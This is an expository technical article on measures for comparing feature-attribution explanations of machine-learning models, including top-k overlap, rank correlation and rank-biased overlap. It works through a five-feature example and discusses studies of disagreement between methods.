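# Rank-biased overlap, comprehensiveness and sufficiency: measures for comparing feature-attribution explanations

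## Feature attributions as rankings, and two ways to compare them

Rank-biased overlap, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measures for comparing feature attributions, which are explanations of a machine-learning model's output. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a word in a film review or a column in a loan application. A feature-attribution method gives every feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output on that input. There are many such methods, and they often rank different features highest for the same output. Rank-biased overlap measures how similar two orderings of the features are. Comprehensiveness measures how removing the top features from the input changes the model's output, and sufficiency measures how keeping only those features changes it.

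### What an attribution method produces

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions for a model F that turns n features into a score, an input x, and a baseline x′, which is a neutral input such as an all-black image. An attribution vector is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to F(x) relative to the baseline. The numbers are usually signed, since a feature can lower the score as well as raise it. In many methods they add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as the nearest thing the field has to a universal target.

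The definition does not specify what a "contribution" is, and each method defines it differently. Six of these methods are relevant below.

- Gradients: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of the model's score with respect to each pixel and use its size, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would move the output a lot.
- Integrated gradients: Sundararajan and colleagues average the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiply by the distance the feature has moved.
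- Occlusion: Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, cover one part of an image at a time with a grey square and monitor the classifier's output.
- LIME: Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, run the model on many copies of the input with random features missing, and fit a small linear model to the results, whose coefficients are the scores.
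- SHAP: Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, add the features one by one, note how far the expected output moves when each arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival (the Shapley value of game theory).
- Attention: some neural networks compute weights for how heavily each word counts in an internal average, and some researchers read those weights directly as importance scores.

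These methods can give different results even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient method assigns x an attribution of 0, although the output depends only on x. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, assigns x an attribution of 1, the full change in output from the baseline.

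Their second case uses the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so the output to explain is 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of it to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. Occlusion, if covering a feature means setting it to 0, attributes 1 to each, because setting either feature to 0 reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the first two answers "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function would decide between them.

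### From scores to rankings and sets

Different methods score features in different units, so a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are not directly comparable. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) heard this from 24 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Comparisons therefore usually start by discarding part of the vector of scores.

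The mildest simplification is to sort the features by score and keep only the order, which gives a ranking. This discards the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 give the same ranking as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, though the first set describes a model that depends almost entirely on one feature and the second describes a model that depends on three about equally.

Sorting features by score also requires deciding whether to keep the signs. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu. Sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Suppose sneezing scores 0.5, headache 0.3 and "no fatigue" −0.4. "No fatigue" comes last when the features are sorted by signed value, but second when they are sorted by magnitude, and the ranking by magnitude doesn't show that it counted against the diagnosis.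 The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues contain only magnitudes, so they can only be sorted by magnitude.

Two practical problems also complicate the comparison. LIME allows at most K features to have non-zero coefficients, to keep the explanation readable, so it gives no order below place K. The methods also don't always score the same items. Simonyan and colleagues score single pixels, taking the largest value across the colour channels, while LIME scores patches of similar pixels. Comparing their rankings requires first converting both to a common set of features.

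A top-k set is the k highest-ranked features with their order ignored. It also discards everything below the cut, and it separates the features at places k and k + 1 even if their scores are almost equal. A rationale is a set of features, without scores, offered as the explanation of an output. It need not come from a ranking. For example, a person who underlines the words that make a review negative has produced a rationale. Choosing a threshold reduces an attribution vector to a rationale, but the ranking can't be recovered from the result. A comparison between a method's scores and a person's underlining therefore either cuts the scores to a set or leaves one side without an order.

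### Agreement and faithfulness

Two explanations of the same output can be compared by their agreement or their faithfulness. Agreement is how similar they are to each other, and it can be measured from the explanations alone. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the input, and measuring it requires some knowledge of the model beyond the explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call faithfulness "correctness" and note that it is also called "fidelity".

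Agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness when methods share a flaw. On the function that goes flat at x = 1, the gradient method gives x a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation also return zero for a feature whose gradient vanishes at the input. The three methods would therefore agree perfectly there while wrongly giving the function's only feature a score of zero.

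Disagreement between two attributions does not show that either is mistaken. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives one half to each feature. With baseline (1, 0), it gives nothing to x₁ and everything to x₂, since only x₂ changes between that baseline and the input. The model, output and method are the same in both cases, but the two vectors compare the input with different alternatives. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only so far as the methods share such choices. LIME and integrated gradients, for example, seldom do, so a low agreement score between them is seldom informative about the model.

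A dispute over attention weights shows how easily the two questions are confused. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a model faithfully, its weights should correlate with gradient-based scores, and different weights should produce different outputs. The first test measures agreement with another method, whose faithfulness is equally open to doubt. The second examines the model itself. They found that randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, although the results were better for simpler networks. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation. They also found that even when alternative weights could be constructed, those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test.

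### Why there is seldom a true attribution to check against

We could measure faithfulness directly by comparing an attribution vector with the true one, but we don't have the true vector for a trained model on real data.

Part of the trouble is that "true" can mean two things. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the correct label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. People often know a good deal about the first, but faithfulness concerns the second, and the two can differ greatly. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which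 have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An expert on religion would not have chosen these words, so the expert's choices would be the wrong standard for judging explanations of this model.

Researchers cannot read the second kind of truth directly off the model either. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers have to use indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. The obvious test is to remove a feature and see how the model's score changes, but on natural data something has to replace the feature, and the result may be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training. If the score then drops, the feature may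 have mattered, or the model may just be reacting to a strange input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between an artefact of the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

Synthetic data are the main exception. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on artificial images of birds whose parts, such as the wings, can be removed cleanly, and extend the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses three kinds of artificial table for which each feature's contribution can be derived analytically or numerically. These benchmarks are very useful, but they still depend on how importance is defined. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part as the drop in output when that part alone is removed, which is the same quantity that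 occlusion computes. On a function like min(x₁, x₂), occlusion would therefore be right and integrated gradients wrong by definition. For benchmarks that take the correct attributions from the design of the data instead, Baer and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not guarantee that the trained model relies on the features its designers intended.

### Plausibility to people

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because someone who already understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. People can judge plausibility, which the paper defines as how convincing an explanation is to humans. Human-marked answers are unsuitable for a related reason: they show what a model ought to have used, but a faithful explanation must also be possible when the model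 is wrong.

Usefulness is also a poor guide to whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, as their invented example shows. Suppose an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The newsgroup classifier is the reverse case. "Posting" and "Host" look like nonsense as reasons, but the explanation was valuable because it showed that nobody should have trusted the model.

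Researchers commonly measure plausibility by comparing a method's top features with words that annotators have marked, as in the ERASER benchmark of text tasks. Sun compared several forms of explanation and found that those built from pairs of text spans did best on most properties, but that their comprehensiveness was in tension with their match to human annotations. A method chosen for its resemblance to human highlights may therefore be less faithful.

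Whether more faithful explanations help people is a separate empirical question. Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants highlighted time series and asked them to predict the decisions of a simulated classifier. The highlighted region overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People reading explanations may not notice small improvements in a faithfulness score.

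Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, which requires a numerical measure.

### A running example

We can compare the measures on a small model whose correct feature ranking is known. It has five features, A to E, with weights 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. All five are present, so the output is the sum of their weights, 1.0. Removing a feature subtracts its weight from the output.

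The features in this example do not interact, so each has the same effect regardless of which others are present or the order in which they are added. If presence counts as 1 and absence as 0, gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP all give the same scores, which are the weights. LIME does too if the number of features is not capped. The scores still depend on how absence is defined. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score as the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the data. Under that rule, a feature A that is present in 90% of all inputs would score only 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04, below a rare E at nearly 0.05. The example avoids this by fixing what removing a feature does.

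Three methods, P, Q and R, rank the five features as follows.

| Place | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.40) | C (0.20) | A (0.40) |
| 2 | B (0.25) | B (0.25) | B (0.25) |
| 3 | C (0.20) | A (0.40) | D (0.10) |
| 4 | D (0.10) | D (0.10) | C (0.20) |
| 5 | E (0.05) | E (0.05) | E (0.05) |

Method P ranks the features in the correct order of their weights. Q and R each differ from P by one swap of two features. Q has the wrong feature in first place, though its top three features are the same as P's. R matches P in the first two places but has D in third place, where P has C. Is Q or R closer to P?

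## Top-k overlap and rank correlation

Q is closer to P by set overlap, because the two have the same top three features. But R is closer by rank correlation, which compares order, because it differs from P only in swapping two neighbouring features.

### Overlap between top-k sets

Let S and T be the top-k sets of two rankings. Top-k intersection is the share of the k features that the sets have in common, |S ∩ T| / k. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number in the two sets combined, |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|. Both run from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets. With k = 3, P and Q have the same top set, {A, B, C}, so both measures equal 1. R's top set, {A, B, D}, shares two features with P's, so their intersection is 2/3, or about 0.67. The two sets combined contain four features, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

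When both sets have k members, the choice between overlap and Jaccard similarity matters little. If the sets share a fraction o of their members, their Jaccard similarity is o / (2 − o), so the two measures always rise and fall together. The choice of k matters much more. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five explanation methods by the Jaccard similarity of their top 20 tokens. One reason it gives for preferring Jaccard is that the measure needs no threshold once the sets are defined, but taking the top 20 tokens already sets a threshold. In the running example, the choice of k determines the result.

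| k | Jaccard, P and Q | Jaccard, P and R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

R is closer to P at k = 1 and k = 2, Q is closer at k = 3, and from k = 4 there is nothing to choose between them. (Rank-biased overlap, which averages over all depths with the most weight on the first, puts R closer.)

The value of k also sets the chance level, which is the average score of random rankings. For top-k intersection with n features, the chance level is k/n. If k is 5 and there are seven features, random rankings score 0.71 on average. No pair of rankings can score below 0.6, because two sets of five features drawn from seven must share at least three.

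### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of features at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature first, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n features,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. Five features make ten pairs. Q reverses three of P's pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. R reverses only C and D, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

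Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on places instead of scores. If no features tie, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a feature moves between the two rankings. In Q, A and C each move two places, so Σd² is 8 and rho is 0.6. In R, C and D each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.9. Because rho squares the distances, one long move costs more than several short ones that add up to the same distance.

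Both formulas assume that no two features tie, but LIME's cap on the number of features leaves all the others tied at zero. Kendall's tau-b corrects for ties by replacing the denominator with √(N₁N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. *MCIR* (2026), a paper on attribution for features that depend on one another, uses (1 − τ_b)/2 to measure disagreement over the whole ranking. Without ties, this is the share of discordant pairs. The paper reports top-k Jaccard separately, which is sensible because the two measures can differ widely.

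Tau gives a disagreement the same weight wherever it occurs in the ranking, which is a weakness when comparing explanations. Swapping A and B at the top of P gives a tau of 0.8 between the old and new rankings, and so does swapping D and E at the bottom. Rho is 0.9 in both cases. But the first swap puts the wrong feature at the top, while the second reorders two features that together account for only 0.15 of an output of 1.0.

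Long inputs make this much worse. A review of 500 different words has 124,750 word pairs, and only 45 of them are within the top ten. Completely reversing the order of the top ten would lower tau only from 1 to about 0.9993, even though anyone who reads just the first ten words of each explanation would see opposite orderings.

### Six measures drawn from interviews

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked at three American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers built six measures from what the interviewees counted as a disagreement. The first four use the top-k features by magnitude, and the last two use any set of features the user picks.

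- Feature agreement is top-k intersection under another name. For 21 of the interviewees the top features were the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the first five to ten.
- Rank agreement is the share of the k places at which both rankings have the same feature. 18 interviewees paid close attention to order.
- Sign agreement is the number of features that are in both top-k sets with the same sign, divided by k. 19 interviewees cared about direction. One described two explanations of a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted for the denial in one and against it in the other.
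- Signed rank agreement requires the same feature, place and sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's rho on the chosen features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of chosen features that both rankings put in the same order. 16 interviewees checked particular pairs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

If there are no ties, pairwise rank agreement equals (1 + τ)/2 on the same features, so it adds no information beyond Kendall's τ. Its scores look more favourable because its chance level is 0.5 rather than 0.

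If every method gives every feature a positive score, the measures have the following values on the running example. The top-k measures use k = 3, and the others use all five features.

| Measure | P and Q | P and R | Closer to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-3 intersection) | 1.00 | 0.67 | Q |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.50 | Q |
| Sign agreement | 1.00 | 0.67 | Q |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.67 | R |
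| Signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.67 | R |
| Spearman's rho | 0.60 | 0.90 | R |
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | 0.80 | R |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 | R |

Rank agreement is very strict. Suppose a fourth method ranks the features E, A, B, C, D. A to D are in the right order, but each is one place too low, so the method's rank agreement with P is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version, weighted rank agreement, in which a shared feature earns 1 − |difference in place|/k instead of either 1 or 0. The fourth method then scores 0.44. Weighted rank agreement was higher on their data, so some of the disagreement that rank agreement detects consists of small displacements.

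### What set overlap leaves out

P's top three features are A, B, C, and Q's are the same features in reverse order, C, B, A. Top-3 Jaccard is therefore at its highest, but Krishna and colleagues' variant of rank correlation, which uses only the features in either top-k set, equals −1, the lowest possible value. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which compares repeated SHAP explanations of the same input, notes that the Jaccard distance ignores order and reports rank-biased overlap alongside it.

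Disagreement below place k can be just as large. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) resampled the rows of a synthetic vehicle dataset 100 times and compared the resulting rankings. The top eight features were the same every time (Jaccard similarity 1.00) and their order barely changed (tau 0.98), but tau over the full ranking was only 0.22. Someone who wants the main reasons for a prediction can ignore the lower places, but they matter when checking that a protected attribute had little influence.

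Near-ties at the top-k boundary cause the opposite problem, a low score for a trivial difference. If C and D had weights of 0.151 and 0.149 instead of 0.20 and 0.10, the top-3 Jaccard for P and R would still be 0.5. LIME and sampling versions of SHAP give slightly different attributions each time they run, so chance alone can move a nearly tied feature into or out of the top k.

One way to choose k is to stop where the ranking becomes unreliable. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explanation method 50 times on the same input to estimate the distribution of each feature's score. Their measure, k-stability, is the largest k for which the score distributions of neighbouring features in the ranking overlap less than a chosen limit. In their tests with a random forest on the Mobile dataset, SHAP's ranking was reliable at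 least as far down as LIME's on 96% of inputs, while LIME's was reliable at least as far down as SHAP's on 16%. On two other datasets, however, SHAP returned practically the same scores in every run, so even features with trivially different scores counted as perfectly separated.

Rank correlation and set overlap both discard the sizes of the scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into between three and ten bands before passing them to a fixed random forest that predicts income. In every condition, the median overlap of the top three features before and after the grouping was 1.00, and the median rho was at least 0.979. Yet with three bands of equal width, the median change in SHAP's score for age was about 59 times the change from running SHAP again. A bank that tells an applicant how much age counted would give a different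 number after the grouping, and neither measure would reveal the change.

Patel also ran each method twice on unchanged input and found a median rho between runs of 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Any comparison between the two should include these figures, because LIME is unlikely to match another method more closely than it matches its own previous run.

### Near misses in images

The boundary problem is most severe in images, where the features are pixels and neighbouring pixels usually carry similar information. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that imperceptibly alter an image to change its attribution map. Researchers had judged such attacks by the top-k intersection between the maps before and after. Kamath and colleagues found that a shift of one or two pixels is enough to lower this score sharply, even if the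 highlighted area still lies on the same object. By this measure, random noise could appear to change the map as much as a purpose-built attack.

To fix this, they count a pixel as matched if it falls near a top-k pixel of the other map. Let N_w(S) be all the pixels within a square window of side 2w + 1 around any pixel in S. They call |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k precision and |N_w(S) ∩ T| / k recall. With w = 0, both reduce to ordinary top-k intersection. For one photograph of a flower, with k = 1,000, the intersection between the maps from before and after an attack was 0.14. Windows of 3 by 3 pixels raised precision to 0.37, and windows of 5 by 5 raised it to 0.62. For rank correlation, they average each pixel's score with those of its neighbours, then compute tau or rho on the smoothed map.

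The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. On ImageNet photographs with random noise added, the top-k intersection for integrated gradients was 0.26 for an ordinary network and 0.19 for a network trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. Recall with 7-by-7 windows was 0.71 for the ordinary network and 0.73 for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's attributions were therefore more stable by top-k intersection but very slightly less stable by windowed recall.

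Exact pixel matching is almost certainly too strict. But Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the windows can never lower the score, so the higher scores are not themselves evidence that the new measure is better. They also propose picking top pixels that are spread out over the image. Combined with 5-by-5 windows, this raises recall for the flower from 0.14 to 0.95. A thousand well-spaced pixels with windows of that size can cover up to 25,000 pixels, about half of a 224-by-224 image, so pixels picked at random could score close to 0.5. The 0.95 is difficult to interpret without a chance level to compare it with.

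Their survey of human viewers supports the windowed measure less strongly than the percentages suggest. They counted 70% of responses as agreeing with the windowed measure and 30% as agreeing with top-k intersection. But the 70% includes people who found the two maps the same, people who found them different but both relatable to the image, and people who preferred the map from the altered image. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreement with top-k intersection.

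### The disagreement study of 2022

Krishna and colleagues applied their six measures to six attribution methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The models they explained are old and small by present standards. Four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, used seven features to classify defendants in the COMPAS dataset by risk of reoffending and 20 features to classify German loan applicants by credit risk. A recurrent network sorted news sentences by topic, and an image network, ResNet-18, recognised objects.

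For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that their orders were closer to opposite than to identical. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures, partly because their chance levels are higher. With k = 5 and seven features, as in the study, the chance level of feature agreement is 0.71. Chance is 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement, 0.14 for rank agreement and 0 for rank correlation, so raw values on the different measures aren't comparable.

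Rank agreement fell as k grew. For random rankings it would stay at 1/n for every k, so the drop suggests that the methods agreed most in the first few positions.

On the news sentences, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which is true only if two methods count as disagreeing on a word when they rank it one place apart. Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradients times input was 0.61 on the same data.

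On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored segments of each picture and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues infer that feature size may matter a great deal. This is plausible, especially given Kamath and colleagues' findings about pixels, but the two comparisons also involve different methods. The number of features seems to matter less than one might guess. Adding tabular datasets with up to 128 features produced no drastic change, though LIME and KernelSHAP did agree less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

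The pattern of agreement between methods is perhaps more informative than the amount. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently matched SmoothGrad, and gradients times input matched integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The first pair uses only the gradient, while the second also multiplies it by the input's value or its distance from a baseline. This fits Sarpong and Commey's warning about comparing methods that compute different quantities.

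In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had chosen the defendant for whom the two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they settle such conflicts in their own work, 86% of respondents described ad hoc rules or were unsure. Participants who favoured KernelSHAP, for example, said that it was common for tabular data or that they knew it better.

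Low agreement has persisted with newer models. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers interpret genomic models, compares five attribution methods on three large DNA models. It finds low agreement between them by both Spearman's rho and the Jaccard similarity of the top 20 positions, and the result is not due to any single model.

### A credit-risk audit from 2026

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026), Pratama and Tseng reported a case where overlap and correlation gave different impressions of the same two rankings. They trained a combination of four boosted-tree models and a neural network to predict loan defaults from 17 features, then ranked the features once by SHAP and once by LIME, using average importance over a sample of applicants.

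SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Kendall's tau for those eight was 0.43 (p = 0.18), and Spearman's rho was 0.52 (p = 0.18). Pratama and Tseng conclude that the two methods agree on which features matter but not on their order.

Both parts of that conclusion need qualifying. Ten is more than half of the 17 features, so two random rankings would share about 5.9 of their top ten on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time. The evidence that the methods agree on which features belong in the top ten is therefore only moderate. With k = 3, the methods shared one feature.

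A tau of 0.43 on eight features means that the two methods ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way. Significance at the 5% level would have required at least 23. This doesn't show that the orders are unrelated, since a test on eight features could easily miss a moderate correlation. Restricting tau to the shared features, however, excluded the most striking disagreement. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP, so it was not among the eight.

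For comparison, Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP to each of the five component models. On average, two models shared 8.6 of their top ten features and had a tau of 0.78. Changing the attribution method therefore changed the feature order more than changing the model did.

The order mattered in practice because the system averaged the SHAP and LIME scores and passed the top four features to a language model, which wrote an explanation for the loan officer. Pratama and Tseng point out that averaging two conflicting orders produces a third order that neither method supports. They suggest combining the sets of features instead and weighting each feature equally.

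## How rank-biased overlap is defined and computed

Comparing search engines raises a problem similar to comparing attribution methods. Two engines answering the same query return long ranked lists that share only some pages, and most people look at just the first few results. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, found that no existing measure for comparing such lists had all the properties they needed. They proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO), which averages the overlap between two rankings over every depth instead of relying on one value of k.

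Tan and Clarke (2014), in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference*, describe what a measure for comparing search rankings should do. It should give more weight to a change in the third result than to a change in the 103rd. It should handle items that appear in only one of the lists, which Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho cannot do. It also shouldn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off, and the score computed from the first k places should bound the score that could result from seeing more of the lists.

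Attribution methods usually rank the same features, so missing items are less of a problem than they are for search engines, except when a method such as LIME returns only a few features. Two other properties of rank-biased overlap are more useful here. It gives more weight to the top ranks, unlike rank correlation, and it doesn't need a cut-off, unlike top-k overlap.

### The formula and the reader behind it

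Let U_d and V_d be the sets of the first d items in two rankings. Their prefix agreement is the share of those d items that they have in common:

A_d = |U_d ∩ V_d| / d.

This is top-k intersection with k = d. For the three methods in the running example, it has the following values.

| Depth d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_d for P and Q | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A_d for P and R | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

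RBO is a weighted average of these agreements, with weights that shrink by a constant factor p from each depth to the next:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

The parameter p, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. The powers of p sum to 1/(1 − p), so the factor (1 − p) makes the weights sum to 1. The score is therefore 0 for two lists with nothing in common and 1 for two identical lists. At p = 0.8, the first five depths have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, which leaves 0.328 for all greater depths.

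The weights come from a model of a reader, which Webber and colleagues adapted from an earlier measure of search quality. The reader starts at the top of both lists. After each position, they continue to the next with probability p and stop with probability 1 − p. The probability of stopping at depth d is therefore (1 − p)p^(d−1), which is the weight in the formula. RBO is the average agreement between the parts of the two lists that the reader has seen when they stop.

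The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p). Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, use p = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so the reader compares 5, 10 and 20 items on average, respectively. They also point out that agreement is a probability. If the reader stops and randomly picks an item they have read in one list, RBO is the probability that they have also read it in the other.

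The model represents someone skimming search results, and people may read explanations differently. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the first five to ten features, which seems more like a fixed habit than a random choice to stop or continue after each feature. Averaging over many such readers would still give most weight to the top few places and progressively less to lower ones.

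### How much weight the top ranks carry

At p = 0.9, the weights of the first ten depths add up to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. This understates the influence of the first ten ranks, because an item in the top ten also belongs to every longer prefix and contributes to the score there too. Including those contributions raises the share of the first ten ranks to about 86%.

The formula for this share is

W_d = 1 − p^d + d × ((1 − p)/p) × [ln(1/(1 − p)) − (p + p²/2 + … + p^d/d)].

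The first part, 1 − p^d, is the total weight of depths 1 to d. The rest is the contribution of the first d items at greater depths, where their share of the prefix falls to d/(d + 1), then d/(d + 2), and so on. Two infinite lists that share only their first ten items, in the same order, would therefore score 0.86 at p = 0.9.

Some researchers work backwards from this share to choose p. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) compares rankings of 13 items and sets p so that about 86% of the weight falls on the first five. Solving the formula for p gives approximately 0.8. The share is similar to the 86% for ten ranks at p = 0.9 because, for values of p between 0.8 and 0.95, the first 1/(1 − p) ranks carry 85% or 86% of the weight. Choosing p by this rule therefore amounts to choosing the reader's average stopping depth.

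All these shares refer to lists that go on indefinitely. For short, complete lists, the weight below the last item needs separate treatment.

### Scores from a visible prefix

The sum in the definition never ends, but real lists do, or at least the visible part does. Webber and colleagues therefore give a lower bound, an upper bound and an extrapolated score between them. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, illustrate the three with a pair of lists whose first six items are

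f, a, d, c, b, g and a, f, d, g, c, e.

The prefix agreements are 0, 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. At p = 0.8, their weighted sum is 0.485. Depths 7 and beyond have a combined weight of p^6, or 0.262, and the three scores use different assumptions about agreement at those depths.

The lower bound assumes that no further items match. The five shared items still count in the longer prefixes, where agreement is 5/7, then 5/8, then 5/9, and so on. These terms add 0.134, for a lower bound of 0.619. With k visible places and X_k shared items, the general expression for the added amount is

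X_k × ((1 − p)/p) × [ln(1/(1 − p)) − (p + p²/2 + … + p^k/k)].

The upper bound assumes that the remaining items match as soon as possible. So far, only the first list contains b, and only the second contains e. If e comes seventh in the first list and b comes seventh in the second, the two prefixes contain the same seven items. Agreement can stay at 1 from there on, which adds the full 0.262 and gives an upper bound of 0.747. If the visible parts had more unmatched items, agreement would take longer to reach 1 and the upper bound would add less than p^k.

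The extrapolated score assumes that agreement stays at its last observed value. It adds 5/6 of 0.262 to the visible sum, which gives 0.703. In general, it equals the weighted sum over the first k depths plus A_k × p^k. Corsi and Urbano say that researchers typically report this score.

As more of each list becomes visible, the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises, but the extrapolated score can move in either direction. The gap between the bounds is 0.128 in this example and is always at most p^k. With 20 visible places and p = 0.8, it would be at most 0.012.

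### Two complete rankings of the same features

When two methods rank all N features, nothing remains unseen, but the infinite sum still assigns a weight of p^N to the depths below the last feature. The reader model suggests how to use it. Someone who would have read past the end has seen every feature in both lists, so their agreement is 1. The score for complete rankings is therefore

S = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d + p^N, summed over d = 1 to N.

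The upper bound and the extrapolated score both reduce to S in this case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses this form. The formula assumes that rankings have no ties, so ties need separate handling. It also does not use the signs of the scores.

Because the weights add up to 1, the easiest way to calculate S by hand is to start from 1 and subtract the missing agreement at each depth. At p = 0.8, Q disagrees with P completely at depth 1 and by half at depth 2:

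S = 1 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.72.

R disagrees with P only at depth 3, where one of the three features differs:

S = 1 − 0.128 × 1/3 = 0.957.

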